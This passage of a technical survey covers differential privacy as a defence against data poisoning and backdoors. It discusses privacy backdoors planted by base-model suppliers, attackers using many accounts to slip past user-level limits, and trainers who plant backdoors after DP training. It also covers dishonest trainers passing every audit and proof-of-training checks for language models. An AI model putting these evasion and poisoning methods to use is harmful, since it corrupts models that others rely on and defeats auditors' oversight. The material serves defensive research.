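Privacy audits usually measure much less leakage than the guarantee allows, and some developers accept a large ε for that reason. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a malicious supplier of a base model can remove this margin. They corrupted the base model of an image classifier, and a developer then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD. Someone with only query access to the finished model could detect whether a chosen record had been in the fine-tuning data almost as reliably as the theory permits. Feng and Tramèr conclude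 that values of ε above 8 are unsafe when the developer can't trust the supplier.

The starting weights can affect an audit's results even if they contain no hidden mechanism. Annamalai and De Cristofaro pretrained models on similar data so that ordinary examples would produce small gradients and the target record would stand out. With a privacy guarantee of ε = 10, their audits measured an ε of 6.48 on handwritten digits and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 and 0.69 when the starting weights were random.

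This kind of leak doesn't help someone looking for an unknown trigger, but it weakens the argument that DP-SGD protects against poisoning better in practice than its formal guarantee implies. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows one record to raise a probability of one in a million to 2.2 percent, and it sets no limit on how far two records can raise it. A supplier might be able to make a few poisoned fine-tuning records have nearly that much effect, although neither paper tested this.

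### What counts as one record

If one person publishes 250 poisoned documents, each two training sequences long, the documents count as 500 records under a per-sequence privacy guarantee, 250 under a per-document guarantee, and one under a per-user guarantee. If a clean model shows a behavior one time in a million, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0 the group-privacy formula limits the behavior to 2.7 times in a million under the per-user guarantee. It sets no limit under the other two.

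The same user-level guarantee keeps a random five-token trigger from leaking, however often that user repeated it. The auditor loses nothing, because the backdoor disappears too. But if the attacker opens 20 accounts, the formula no longer limits the behavior, while the chance of seeing the trigger in 510 outputs stays below one in 100 billion. The auditor's worst case is then possible again, with the attacker using multiple accounts instead of multiple documents.

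A user-level guarantee needs more noise for the same ε, because one user can contribute many examples. It also requires knowing who contributed what, which is rarely possible for text collected from the web.

### Certificates for federated learning

In federated learning, the data is already grouped by user. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the users, who train it on their own devices and send back the changes. For a user-level guarantee, the server clips each user's entire update Δᵢ to a maximum length S and adds noise:

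new model = old model + (1/m) · [Σ clip(Δᵢ, S) + noise],

where m is the number of users in the round. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, calculated how many malicious users such a system can tolerate. Like the voting certificates for single records, theirs compare the leading answer's average probability p₁ with the runner-up's p₂ in models trained on clean data. The prediction can't change as long as the number of malicious users is below

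K = (1/2ε) · ln [(p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

Their main test used 200 users and a model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. With ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, the model was 97 percent accurate, and the certificates covered up to about four malicious users. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, the formula gives K = 3.4, so three malicious users can't change the answer. Even complete confidence would raise K only to 4.5, because δ is fairly large. A smaller ε helps only up to a point, since the added noise makes the model less confident.

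Xie and colleagues also compared user-level and image-level protection at an ε of about 0.4. The user-level certificates covered roughly five users, who together could hold about 1,250 poisoned images, while the image-level guarantee covered only 12 images. The comparison is approximate because the image-level system had 10 users instead of 200. Five users is also slightly more than the maximum of about four that they report elsewhere.

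Xie and colleagues calculated these certificates for clean test images. The formula also holds for images that contain a trigger, but a defender has to know the trigger to apply it to them. They also extended Ma and colleagues' theorem from single records to users, to limit how well attacks such as backdoors can succeed. Xie and colleagues then tested real attacks in which malicious users multiplied their updates by 50 or 100. The scaling made little difference because the server clipped the updates.

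Certification itself weakens the privacy guarantee, because every model trained on the private data adds to the total ε. Xie and colleagues estimated the average probabilities from 1,000 models. For CIFAR photographs, they could certify robustness against four malicious users with a total ε of about 10, but only at a confidence level of 80 percent.

### Secure aggregation

The server in that scheme sees every user's update, which can reveal private data. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, as *CQSA* (2026) explains. In a simple version, three users have updates of 1, 2 and 9 and agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as 40, −25 and −15. Each user adds one of these numbers to their update, so they send 41, −23 and −6. The server gets the correct total of 12 but can't tell that one update was much larger than the others.

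Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't look for suspicious ones or clip them. The user-level guarantee requires each update to be clipped, so the users' devices have to do it. An attacker who controls a device can skip the clipping unless the protocol also checks the size of each hidden update.

If the clipping is reliable, user-level DP can make up for the server's inability to inspect individual updates when only a few users are malicious. Against 20 colluding accounts, DP's formal limit on influence may be useless, and the server also can't notice that 20 updates are unusually similar. Secure aggregation without DP is worse for security because it prevents inspection without limiting anyone's influence.

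The leak-based scanner works on the finished model, so secure aggregation doesn't remove the evidence it uses. But an auditor who finds a trigger can't trace it to the user who planted it.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out that secure aggregation also doesn't stop the server from changing the finished model. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) proposes that users check the server with backdoors of their own. A user plants a temporary signal in an update and tests whether the combined model responds to it. If the model doesn't respond, the server may have left the update out. Further training then erases the signal. In tests on image classifiers, the method detected cheating servers with high probability.

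### When the trainer can't be trusted

A trainer can plant a backdoor without breaking the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy survives any later processing that doesn't use the private data again. A company could run DP-SGD correctly on medical records, then plant a backdoor by training the resulting model on invented examples that contain a trigger. The guarantee for the medical records would still hold.

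The privacy guarantee can also be false or nearly meaningless. *GPM* (2025) mentions that earlier versions of macOS collected data with values of ε too large to offer real protection, and warns that a deliberately compromised privacy mechanism can look just like one that works as claimed.

Privacy audits can show that a privacy guarantee is false, and they have found bugs in several DP-SGD programs, but they can't confirm that a guarantee is true because they only measure a lower bound on ε. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) proved that for any private training method, a dishonest trainer can build a version that passes every audit limited to submitting data and examining the results, yet reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure.

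Bell and colleagues propose checking the training itself with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. For a simple classifier trained on a dataset the size of MNIST, their check took about three hours on a laptop, while an earlier method took about 100. It works only for models whose training error has no misleading local minima, which excludes neural networks like today's language models. It also wouldn't show that the training data hadn't been poisoned.

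#### Checking individual training steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, October 2025) presents a more practical check for language models, called proof of training steps.

1. The trainer performs one training step and gives the auditor the starting weights, the new weights, the batch of data and all the settings, including the random seed.
2. The auditor freezes the model's early layers and repeats the step on the last layer or last few layers.
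3. The auditor compares the two sets of new weights for those layers, and rejects the step if they differ by more than a threshold.

If the trainer claims to have used a clean batch but secretly used a poisoned one, the weights won't match those the clean batch would have produced. In most of the models tested, checking only the last layer was enough to detect the difference when about 10 percent of the batch was poisoned. In Llama 3.2 1B, 50 percent of the batch had to be poisoned, but checking a few more layers helped. The check also detected up to three hidden poisoned steps, and was sometimes three times as fast as the training step.

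The tests covered only fine-tuning of models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer and auditor need identical hardware, and the method is poorly suited to LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged. The method also becomes less reliable when the auditor checks several steps at once.

Even a perfect match shows only that the trainer used the declared data. If an outsider poisoned that data, or the trainer openly declares a poisoned batch, the auditor gets the same weights and accepts the step, so someone still has to inspect the data.

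The check also conflicts with privacy, because the auditor needs the actual training examples. To repeat a DP-SGD step, the auditor would also need the exact noise, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. The privacy guarantee would then no longer protect the data from the auditor, though it might still protect it from the model's users.
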